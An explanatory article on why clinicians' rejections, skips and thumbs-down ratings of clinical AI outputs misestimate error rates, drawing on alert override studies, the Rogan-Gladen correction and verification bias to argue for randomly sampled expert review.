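# Why rejections and skips are poor measures of clinical AI accuracy, and how to combine automated and expert review

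## What a clinical AI tool records about its users' responses

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or information about a particular patient during care. The most familiar kind uses hand-written rules, such as one that shows a warning when a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose allergy list contains penicillin. Other tools use models trained on past scans or patient data, and the newest use large language models (LLMs), which read the notes in a chart and write about them. Hospitals run these tools side by side, mostly inside the electronic health record, and typically log what each tool displayed, to whom, and what that person did next.

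Such a log is recorded automatically and takes little effort to keep. Checking whether the software was right takes much more work, because someone with clinical training has to review the patient's record. A hospital that wants to know how well its AI performs is therefore tempted to count clicks instead.

An *output* is one alert, score, summary, draft or answer that a tool gives a clinician. Three terms describe what the user does with it. An *acceptance* is a recorded act in its favour, such as following an alert, signing a draft unedited or clicking a thumbs-up. A *rejection* is a recorded act against it, such as overriding an alert, declining a suggestion or clicking a thumbs-down. A *skip* is an output that appeared on the screen and got no recorded response, or that the user closed without judging it. A *wrong output* is one that expert reviewers, with the patient's record open, judge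 incorrect, unsafe or missing something that matters. The *error rate* is the share of wrong outputs among all outputs in a period.

### Five kinds of tool

Medication alerts compare a new order with the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other drugs. Some interrupt the doctor, who must click something to continue, while passive alerts appear as a line of text beside the order and need no reply. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examines passive alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where 374,133 medication orders set off 39,286 alerts in eleven months.

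A risk score is a number calculated from vital signs and laboratory values, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score may appear in a column of the ward's patient list, where nobody has to click on it, so such scores get little feedback. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* counts ratings and comments on alerts at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. It leaves out predictive models because the two health systems had not yet built an equivalent way to collect feedback on them.

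Image-reading aids mark suspected abnormalities on a scan. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) uses a brain-bleed detector as its example and reports that most deployed radiology tools lack robust performance monitoring. The radiologist's real response to such a tool is the report she signs, which is stored in a different system from the tool's log. Some tools add buttons for direct feedback. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a lung-nodule detector that lets radiologists flag false positives and report lesions the software missed.

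Chart summaries and chat tools answer questions about a patient's record. One such tool, Scout, at Duke University's health system, links every claim in its answer to the note or data point it is based on. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that each task creates one log entry connecting a user, a patient's chart, a response and its citations. Over eleven months, 2,635 users generated 80,465 entries.

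The same model can draft text for the clinician, such as a discharge summary or a reply to a patient's message. About one in seven Scout tasks was a request for a clinical document or note. A drafting tool can record more about the clinician's response than the other tools can, because software can compare the draft with the text the clinician finally signed.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately comment on the output, with a thumbs up or thumbs down, a rating or a typed reason. Feedback is implicit when someone infers the user's opinion from an action that had another purpose, such as finishing an order or correcting a sentence.

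| Tool | Explicit feedback | Implicit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Medication alert | Override reason, comment, smiley rating | Cancelling, changing or keeping the order |
| Risk score | Rating or comment, where the screen offers one | Opening the details; ordering a test soon afterwards |
| Image-reading aid | Flagging a false positive; reporting a missed lesion | Agreement between the aid's mark and the signed report |
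| Chart summary or chat | Thumbs, free-text comment | Copying text; asking again in other words |
| Drafted note or message | Rating, comment | Inserting, editing, deleting, signing unchanged |

Users rarely give explicit feedback. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from an LLM chat tool in the health record of an academic medical centre, where a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button follow every response. Users clicked one of them in 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. They rate alerts far less often. In a study at Mass General Brigham, every alert displayed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face, and users clicked one of the faces 6,028 times out of 21.3 million, or about 0.03%.

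The same users typed 393,444 comments while overriding alerts. These comments are explicit in form, but much of their content is clinical documentation entered in the wrong place. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* gives the example of an alert about metal implants that appears when someone orders an MRI scan. Clinicians answered it with remarks like "implant is MRI compatible", apparently expecting the MRI staff to see them, but the staff never did. Some users typed their passwords into the comment box.

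Implicit feedback is plentiful, at least in conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes 109 general-purpose chats in which annotators labelled every user turn after the first. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user turns contained some feedback. The paper describes this feedback as a noisy signal for improving a model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) disputes that, arguing that the LLM judges usually used to score improvements often fail to recognise a genuine correction. Neither paper is about medicine, and they disagree about whether a model can learn from what users write. Even if it can, that gives a hospital no reason to think that the number of complaints measures the number of errors.

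### The same click in different interfaces

A doctor has to close an interruptive alert to finish the prescription, so the click may show only that the doctor wanted to move on. A reference guide from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists four possible reasons that users consistently click through an alert: it appears at the wrong time in the visit, it goes to the wrong person, its wording is ambiguous, or the clinician finds it unhelpful or inappropriate. Only the last is closely related to whether the alert was correct, and it reflects the clinician's impression.

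Analysts then classify these responses in different ways. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts a response only when the clinician took a clinical action, such as placing an order. Acknowledging, deferring and dismissing an alert all score zero, so an alert that nobody read is treated the same as one that a doctor considered and declined. *Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Sedative-Hypnotic Prescribing in Older Adults* counts ignored alerts separately, and they made up 68% of outpatient and 60% of inpatient alerts. A hospital that switched from one scheme to the other would report different figures even if its alerts had not changed.

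Storage rules also affect which responses are recorded. Mass General Brigham's database keeps a frown rating without a comment as a negative score. Vanderbilt's system keeps the score only if the user also writes a comment, so it discards the same rating.

Even a cancelled order, which seems the clearest sign that a physician accepted a warning, can be misleading. In Seoul, the log treated an alert as followed if the order changed, but Park and colleagues reviewed the patients' records and found that many physicians had deleted the prescription and then entered it again. They counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Of the 182 alerts in their sample that the log listed as not overridden, at least 155 became overrides on review, based on their published counts. The proportion will be lower elsewhere, because they deliberately picked alerts that physicians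 often override.

### What a monitor may be asking

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme in use at Stanford Health Care, which divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. To interpret user responses, it helps to divide monitoring more finely, into five questions: is the system running, is the output correct, is it safe, is it useful, and does it improve care?

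Users can be quick to notice when something breaks. One of the two health systems in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* had an alert warning anaesthetists about patients on monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older class of antidepressant. A staff member temporarily changed the rule to fire for every adult to make it easier to take a screenshot, and the change accidentally went into the live system. Users began submitting frowns within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the rule within four hours, but by then the alert had appeared in 2,042 encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day.

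Correctness is harder to measure, because users can only object to errors they notice. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke who were testing a Scout task that drafts discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. Yeh and colleagues note that the result looked plausible, and that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the error. The testers caught it before any affected draft reached a chart. If the task had gone live with this error, a busy doctor might well have signed the summary, and the log would have recorded an acceptance.

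A thumbs-down also doesn't measure safety, because it doesn't show how much harm an error could do. A summary that gives the wrong date for a past clinic visit is probably harmless, but one that gives the wrong date for a patient's last dose of blood thinner before surgery could be lethal.

User responses most directly reflect how useful the user finds the tool. Unell and colleagues treat rejection as a noisy sign of low perceived utility and point out that a user may reject an objectively correct answer because its style or context did not suit. They also trained a classifier to predict rejections before the tool had responded, using the question, the user's professional role, the department and the language model in use. It did moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.719, which means that it ranked a rejected query above an accepted one about 72% of the time. Some of its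 predictive power may come from hard questions that the model answers badly. But adding role, department and model to the question raised the score from 0.618 to 0.719, which fits the idea that groups of users differ in what they will put up with.

In a survey, a hundred early Scout users gave the tool an average of 4 out of 5 for both value and quality. Nobody linked their answers to the tasks they had run, so the ratings are not evidence that any particular response was good.

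Determining whether care improves takes data on what happened to patients and some comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) cautions that evaluating a model against outcomes such as death or readmission takes a great deal of time, data integration and analytical skill, and that most health systems lack the staff or money to do it comprehensively.

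If someone follows it up, a user's comment can sometimes show whether an alert was correct as well as whether it was useful. An alert at one of the two health systems warned anaesthetists when a patient about to have coronary bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. One user overrode it, commenting that the patient had already had one. Staff found two doses of carvedilol in the chart and discovered that the drug was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often. Users of a set of sepsis alerts repeatedly objected that their patients were not septic and that they could not see why the alerts had fired. The team concluded that the main problem was a lack of explanation, so they rewrote the text to show each patient's risk factors and measurements but did not change how often the alerts fired. In both cases,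 staff had to investigate further to find out what kind of problem lay behind the users' objections.

Recent guidance gives such signals roughly this role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists clusters of overrides, along with processing times, IT tickets and incident reports, as material for senior clinicians and safety teams to interpret. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that monitoring that relies on reactive signals, such as user complaints, is unlikely to be enough on its own for generative AI.

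### Right or wrong, against accepted, rejected or skipped

Correctness and response are two separate facts about an output, and every combination of them occurs.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | A warning about penicillin allergy appears on an amoxicillin order; the doctor cancels the order. | An alert correctly calls for a lower dose because of kidney failure; the doctor, tired of alerts, overrides it. | A reading aid marks a real brain bleed; the radiologist has already seen it and moves on without a click. |
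| **Output wrong** | A drafted discharge summary adds up a patient's doses wrongly; the doctor signs it unedited. | An alert reports a missing beta blocker although the patient has had carvedilol; the anaesthetist overrides it. | A chart summary leaves out a recent blood clot; the nurse reads it and never rates it. |

*A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* (McCoy, Waitman and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known version of this idea and predates LLMs. Experts reviewed medication alerts for patients with acute kidney injury and judged separately whether each alert and the clinician's response to it were appropriate. An appropriate response to an appropriate alert is a success, while disregarding an alert that deserved action is non-adherence. Disregarding an inappropriate alert is a justifiable override, and following one, which may harm the patient,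 is an unintended adverse consequence.

These four categories nearly match the first two columns of the table, with two differences. First, McCoy and colleagues judge whether the doctor's response was sound, which can't be determined just from whether the doctor accepted or rejected the alert. A doctor who keeps two interacting drugs and orders extra blood tests has rejected a valid warning but may have acted well. Second, an alert must be more than factually accurate to count as appropriate. A dose warning can agree with the reference book but be pointless for the particular patient, in which case it counts as inappropriate.

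The framework has no category for skips because it was designed for interruptive alerts, which force a response. Park and colleagues applied it to passive alerts, where physicians gave no reasons for their choices, and had to add a category for cases that reviewers could not decide. They classified 382 alerts as 13 successes, 15 cases of non-adherence, 340 justifiable overrides, 8 unintended adverse consequences and 6 undecided cases. These proportions come from a sample of often-overridden alerts. In each of the 8 unintended adverse consequences, a physician followed an inappropriate alert, as people are prone to do with automated advice. A log of clicks would not distinguish these cases from the successes.

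The table has no row for an alert that should have fired but did not, because there was no output for a user to respond to. The lung-nodule aid's button for missed lesions is meant to catch the equivalent failure in imaging, but it works only when the radiologist has found the lesion herself.

The error rate among outputs that appeared on a screen is (*a* + *r* + *s*) / (*A* + *R* + *S*), where *A*, *R* and *S* are the numbers of accepted, rejected and skipped outputs in a month, and *a*, *r* and *s* are the numbers of wrong outputs in each group. The log supplies the denominator, but *a*, *r* and *s* have to come from expert labels, which are reviewers' verdicts on individual outputs, or from an assumption about how clicks relate to errors.

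## Why the rejection rate cannot be converted into an error rate

The rejection rate depends not only on how often the tool is wrong, but also on how often users reject correct outputs and how often they reject wrong ones. The log doesn't record which outputs were correct, so the error rate can't be calculated from the rejection rate. The rejection rate is still the most tempting stand-in because a rejection is the closest thing in the log to a report of an error.

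*R* is the rejection rate, the share of all outputs in a period that users reject. Acceptances and skips both count as not rejected. *e* is the error rate. *d* is the share of wrong outputs that users reject, which is high if they notice errors and bother to object. *f* is the share of correct outputs that users reject, which they may do because they are tired of alerts or dislike the style of an answer.

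If a tool produces *N* outputs, *eN* of them are wrong, and users reject *edN* of those. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are right, and users reject (1 − *e*)*fN* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

*R* = *e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · *f*

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 outputs in one month are wrong, and that users reject 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. The next month, the error rate doubles to 10%, perhaps after a software update. Users also tire of the tool and reject only 20% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones.

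| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First month** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 200 | 950 | 1,150 (11.5%) |
| Not rejected | 300 | 8,550 | 8,850 |
| **Second month** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 200 | 450 | 650 (6.5%) |
| Not rejected | 800 | 8,550 | 9,350 |

In the first month, only 200 of the 1,150 rejected outputs, or 17%, were wrong. Most rejections fell on right outputs because there were nineteen times as many right outputs as wrong ones. In the second month, the number of wrong outputs that nobody rejected rose from 300 to 800, but the rejection rate fell by almost half, so a manager watching the log would think the tool had improved. Reading every rejection would not have uncovered the extra errors, because the rejected outputs included 200 wrong ones each month.

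The rejection rate was more than twice the error rate in the first month and about two thirds of the error rate in the second, so a hospital can't correct the rejection rate by always adjusting it in the same direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same reversal for LLM judges, language models prompted to grade another model's outputs. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones overestimates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

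### Working backwards from rejections

If a hospital knew *d* and *f*, it could solve the equation for the error rate:

*e* = (*R* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen introduced it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. In a hospital's log, a rejection corresponds to a positive test and a wrong output to a case of disease, so *d* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* is its specificity.

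The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on *f*. Take the first month's rejection rate of 11.5% and assume that *d* is 40%:

| Assumed *f* | Implied error rate |
|---|---|
| 8% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 11% | 1.7% |
| 12% | −1.8% |

A manager would struggle to tell from experience whether clinicians reject 8% or 11% of correct outputs, yet assuming 8% gives an error rate six times as high as assuming 11%. Near the true values in this example, a one-percentage-point mistake in *f* changes the estimated error rate by about three points, while the same mistake in *d* changes it by less than 0.2 points. When most outputs are correct, the rejection rate mainly measures how often users reject correct outputs.

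The last row is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative result means the assumed values could not have produced the observed rate. A negative result can expose a bad guess, but many bad guesses give plausible results. Without information about *d* and *f*, the rejection rate rules out almost no error rates. For example, a rejection rate of 11.5% also fits a tool that is wrong half the time, if users reject 13% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones.

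The medication alerts that Park and colleagues reviewed in Seoul provide real values for all four terms. Reviewers judged 354 of the 382 alerts inappropriate, and physicians overrode 340 of those, so *d* was 96%. Physicians also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, so *f* was 54%. The override rate was 92.9% and the error rate 92.7%, but this near match is a coincidence and does not show that one rate can stand in for the other. The 15 appropriate alerts that physicians overrode happened to nearly offset the 14 inappropriate ones that did not count as overrides.

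Those figures count overrides according to the reviewers' reading of the chart. If overrides are counted from the log instead, the connection between overriding and correctness disappears. Of the 200 alerts logged as overridden, 14 (7%) were appropriate, compared with 14 of the 182 (7.7%) logged as not overridden. This makes *d* and *f* almost equal whatever the override rate, so the correction divides by a number close to zero. The sample has only 28 appropriate alerts, all for drugs whose alerts physicians often override, and the reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were appropriate. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that users reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones.

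A hospital therefore has to measure *d* and *f* by having experts label an audit sample. Each output must have a known probability of being drawn for this sample, whatever users did with it.

### Reviewing only the rejected outputs

Experts cannot determine *d* by reviewing only the rejections, although that would be cheaper, because *d* also depends on how many wrong outputs users let pass. In the first month of the example, the experts would correctly find that 17% of the rejections were justified. If users had let 1,300 wrong outputs pass instead of 300, the experts would have reviewed the same rejections and found the same 17%, but the error rate would have been 15% instead of 5%.

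Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with an imaginary cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans and 400 have normal ones. Biopsies of 75 patients with abnormal scans find 50 cancers, and biopsies of 40 patients with normal scans find 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If the biopsy results are typical of each group, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and about 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The scan then detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

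A hospital can make the same correction by reviewing a random sample of the outputs that users did not reject and scaling up the result. The sample needs to be large enough, though, because the estimate depends on the few missed errors it contains. Cronin and Vickers calculate that if the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. In the first month of the worked example, 3.4% of the unrejected outputs are wrong. A reviewer who read 40 of them at random would find no errors about a quarter of the time, and might conclude that users catch every error.

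In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated verifier had accepted and found 5 wrong. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, the paper estimates that 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval, 95 to 963). This estimate is imprecise, but reviewing only the claims the verifier rejected would have given no estimate of the errors among those it accepted.

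The correction also assumes that which outputs the experts saw depended only on whether staff had rejected them. If staff forward the rejections with angry comments, or those involving very sick patients, even the share of justified rejections will be misleading. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues make this point about diagnostic tests in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011), since doctors often use the patient's history as well as the test result to decide whom to examine further.

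They also warn against checking the two groups by different methods. In a study of a physical test for elbow fractures, researchers planned to X-ray patients whose result suggested a fracture and telephone the others after 7 to 10 days, but 181 patients with a reassuring result had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those patients' X-rays to correct the figures, the probability that a reassuring result was right fell below the 97% the test was supposed to reach. A hospital makes the same mistake if its experts examine the charts behind rejected outputs but assume every other output was right unless someone files an incident report.

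### Using old values in a new month

A hospital with a random audit sample can estimate the error rate by counting the wrong outputs in it, without using the rejection rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction is tempting in months with no audit, when the hospital has a new *R* and could combine it with *d* and *f* from an earlier audit. Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the variance of such an estimate:

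[*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + *e*² · *d*(1 − *d*)/*m* + (1 − *e*)² · *f*(1 − *f*)/*r*] / (*d* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of outputs in the new log, and *m* and *r* are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the earlier audit. Suppose the audit covered 400 random outputs, 20 of them wrong, and gave the same *d* and *f* as the first month of the worked example. Counting errors in the audit gives an error rate of 5%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Applying the correction to a new month of 10,000 outputs with the same rejection rate also gives 5%, but the standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 15%. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating *f*, and a larger log would barely reduce it.

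Edwards and colleagues get a similarly imprecise estimate in a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, where 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate of the test's false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

Dividing by (*d* − *f*)² also means that halving the gap between *d* and *f* at least doubles the standard error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about LLM judges and repeats a warning from epidemiology against applying the correction indiscriminately. If almost nothing is rejected, the correction may fail altogether. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge monitoring a commercial chat system reported no defects in one batch of conversations, although it recognised only about a fifth of the known types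 of defect. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

### When a rejection rate is informative

The rejection rate tracks the error rate well when *d* and *f* are far apart and constant. Suppose users reject 90% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. When the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the rejection rate rises from 6.4% to 10.8%. Misjudging *f* by one percentage point changes the estimated error rate by only about one point. With the first month's values of 40% and 10%, the same doubling raises the rejection rate only from 11.5% to 13%. If users also began to reject 8.3% of right outputs instead of 10%, the rejection rate would stay at 11.5%.

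A change of staff can cause a shift of that size. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. The forty prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 overrode an average of 70%. If those forty had left, the overall override rate of 78% would have fallen with no change in the alerts' accuracy.

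The effect of workload is less clear. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Those who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. So a busy month need not change *d* and *f*, but adding more reminders might. Ancker and colleagues could not check whether each of more than a million alerts was correct, so they can't rule out that clinicians who received more reminders also received less useful ones.

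The same clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts (0.9% for nurse practitioners and 0.2% for physicians). When users override nearly every alert, *d* and *f* are both close to 100%, so the override rate can hardly change when accuracy does.

Changing how alerts are displayed can affect the rejection rate much more. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* summarises a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of drug-interaction alerts at two hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital where the system sorted alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital where it did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but a vendor that adds severity levels to its alerts should expect the rejection rate to change even if the rules that generate the alerts stay the same.

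A change in the error rate may alter *d* and *f*. In image-labelling experiments, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) finds that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when a tenth of the images contained one. If clinicians behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves, and its rejection rate will exaggerate the improvement.

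The staff and the screens usually change little from one day to the next, so a sudden jump in rejections over a few hours is worth investigating, even though nobody can convert it into an error rate. The frowns about the antidepressant alert that had begun to fire for every adult were such a signal, and the team found the fault by examining the rule.

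## What experts find when they check rejected outputs

Researchers have been checking rejected medication alerts for more than a decade, longer than any other kind of rejected clinical output. They usually take a sample of overridden alerts and read each patient's chart to decide whether the clinician had good reason to override. The share of justified overrides ranges from nearly all in some groups of alerts to hardly any in others. There are fewer studies of newer AI tools, and some count rejections without checking whether the AI was right.

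### Overridden medication alerts

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate drugs, 96.5% for allergies and 82.5% for alerts suggesting an equivalent from the hospital's list of preferred drugs. It was only 26.4% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's age, and 2.2% for those that did so because of poor kidney function.

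The override rate can be a poor guide to how reliable an alert is. Across two million outpatient medication orders, clinicians overrode kidney and allergy alerts at nearly the same rate (78.0% and 77.4%). But when reviewers checked 600 overrides of all kinds, they judged 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

Results from other reviews vary just as widely. In *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts*, Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined 158,023 allergy alerts, with chart reviews of 250 overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 reviewed overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) examined more than 16,000 interaction alerts from a newly installed ordering system.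 The table also includes a review of 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units and a review of two types of kidney alert, with a sample of 300 for each type.

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Several types, inpatients | 73% | about 60% |
| Several types, outpatients | 53% | 53% |
| Several types, intensive care | 89% | 82% |
| Drug allergies, inpatients and outpatients | 81% | over 96% |
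| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% |
| Drug interactions, new ordering system | 96% | 45% |
| Kidney function, "change the dose" | 100% | 91% |
| Kidney function, "avoid this drug" | 100% | 77% |

In one large teaching hospital system, 461 physicians received 2,455 alerts about interactions and allergies over four days and overrode 93% of them. The table doesn't show whether nearly all the alerts were useless or the physicians were reckless, because the share of appropriate overrides ranges from 45% to 91% among its groups with override rates of 89% or more.

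Even alerts with the same name can differ greatly between hospitals. Overrides of kidney alerts were almost never justified in Nanji and colleagues' study, but they usually were in the last two rows of the table. One possible reason comes from the intensive care review, where the hospital had replaced its own alert rules with a commercial set. After the change, half of the kidney overrides concerned potassium, magnesium and other electrolytes. The reviewers considered those alerts clinically insignificant, and the old system had not included them.

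In Edrees and colleagues' study, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts for high-priority interactions, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. A hospital looking only at override rates might think its staff were handling the dangerous interactions sensibly, because the rate for these was lower than the 96% for all interactions.

The reviewers in these studies generally wrote criteria for each type of alert before judging the charts. In intensive care, two pharmacists worked independently, and a physician settled the cases they disagreed on. The pharmacists' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.89. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the reviewers knew that their 300 cases might include frequent overriders, but they did not know any individual prescriber's override rate, so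 it could not influence their judgments.

How researchers choose the cases also affects the result. The 496 overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, eight from each. About two thirds were appropriate, which is some evidence that frequent overriders are not simply careless, but it doesn't show how often other clinicians' overrides were justified. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 34 increased patients' risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels, and 26 increased their risk of heart damage.

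### Justified overrides of correct alerts

Most of these studies judge whether the clinician's decision was right, but the error rate depends on whether the alert was right. McCoy and colleagues' framework separates the two judgements, and the kidney alerts show that they can differ. Reviewers found that 12.5% of the "change the dose" alerts were appropriate, as were 90.5% of the overrides. These add up to 103%, so in at least 3% of cases the clinician was right to override an appropriate alert. For the "avoid this drug" alerts, the same calculation gives at least 6%.

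Clinicians can be right to override a correct alert, for example in end-of-life care. Some drugs for agitation lengthen the heart's QT interval, the time it takes to recover between beats. Combining two of them can set off a dangerous rhythm, so an alert about the combination may be correct. But when the patient was dying and the aim was comfort, the intensive care reviewers counted the override as appropriate if the dose was reasonable. A hospital that treated every justified override as evidence of a wrong alert would overstate how many of its rejected alerts were wrong.

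Injuries that the drug had caused or might have caused were about six times as likely after overrides the pharmacists judged inappropriate as after those they judged appropriate. The people who assessed the injuries did not know the pharmacists' verdicts. However, 52 of the 56 injuries were only possibly due to the drug, since very sick patients can become confused or develop abnormal heart rhythms for other reasons.

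### AI suggestions that clinicians turned down

A study of image reading can compare the clinician's answer with both the AI's suggestion and the correct diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear, nose and throat doctors to diagnose 100 eardrum images, first without the AI and then, three months later, with its diagnosis shown for each image. The main task was to choose between a perforated eardrum, fluid in the middle ear and neither. Two experienced specialists supplied the correct answers, and the researchers kept only images on which both specialists agreed.

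In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. In 395 of these, the doctor switched to the AI's diagnosis, which the researchers counted as accepting the suggestion. Of those final diagnoses, 95.9% were correct. In the other 104, the doctor rejected the suggestion, and only 33 of those final diagnoses (31.7%) were correct.

The 31.7% is the doctors' accuracy, not the AI's. When a doctor rejected the AI's diagnosis and gave the correct one, the AI must have been wrong, because only one of the three choices could be correct. In the other 71 rejections, the doctor's final answer was wrong, so either the AI was right or both were wrong in different ways. Yi and colleagues do not report how many of the 71 fall into each group.

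In another 33 readings, doctors gave the right diagnosis when working alone but a wrong one later, when the AI suggested the right one. The study did not count these as rejections because the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's. The paper attributes them to doctors reading the same image differently three months later. A hospital's log would still record them as disagreements with the AI.

Doctors' experience affected how often they rejected the AI's suggestions and how often they were right when they did. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the professors rejected 34% of suggestions and were right in 11 of 26 rejections. Senior residents rejected 16% and were right in 14 of 30. Junior residents rejected 20% but were right in only 8 of 48. These percentages are rough because the test included only three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents. It also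 left out completely healthy ears, so doctors in an ordinary clinic would see a different mix of cases.

In some tools, a user can reject a suggestion simply by continuing to work. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists a program that proposed the next words of a report in grey text. The radiologists pressed Tab to accept the words or kept typing to reject them. On the same 50 X-rays, they accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of suggestions.

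These differences are hard to explain by accuracy. The radiologists rated errors in the AI's suggestions on a five-point scale, where a low score meant few errors, and gave scores of 1, 2 and 2. The radiologist who rejected 59% of the suggestions gave the same score as the one who rejected 34%. The three did not see identical suggestions, because the text depended on what each had already typed, and the researchers graded finished reports rather than individual suggestions. Still, someone who already has a sentence in mind may find it easier to keep typing than to read an alternative, even a correct one.

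### Thumbs-down ratings in a chat tool

A thumbs-down in the chat tool that Unell and colleagues studied is a more deliberate rejection. Users rated 1,196 interactions. The researchers kept only the first question in each conversation and removed records with missing data, along with 11 queries from staff who were testing the system for failures. Users had rejected a third of the remaining 878 responses.

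In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of 10 responses, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician called a summary the worst example of false information they had seen. Another complained that a one-paragraph summary omitted the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and admission with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expected more specific detail, while a general summary may have been enough for the nurse practitioners' work.

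That may be right, but the nurse practitioners may instead have rejected fewer summaries because they missed similar gaps in the ones they accepted. The study has no expert labels, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. The two groups also did not ask the same questions about the same patients. The comparison counts responses, not users, so the ten responses to physicians may have gone to only a few people.

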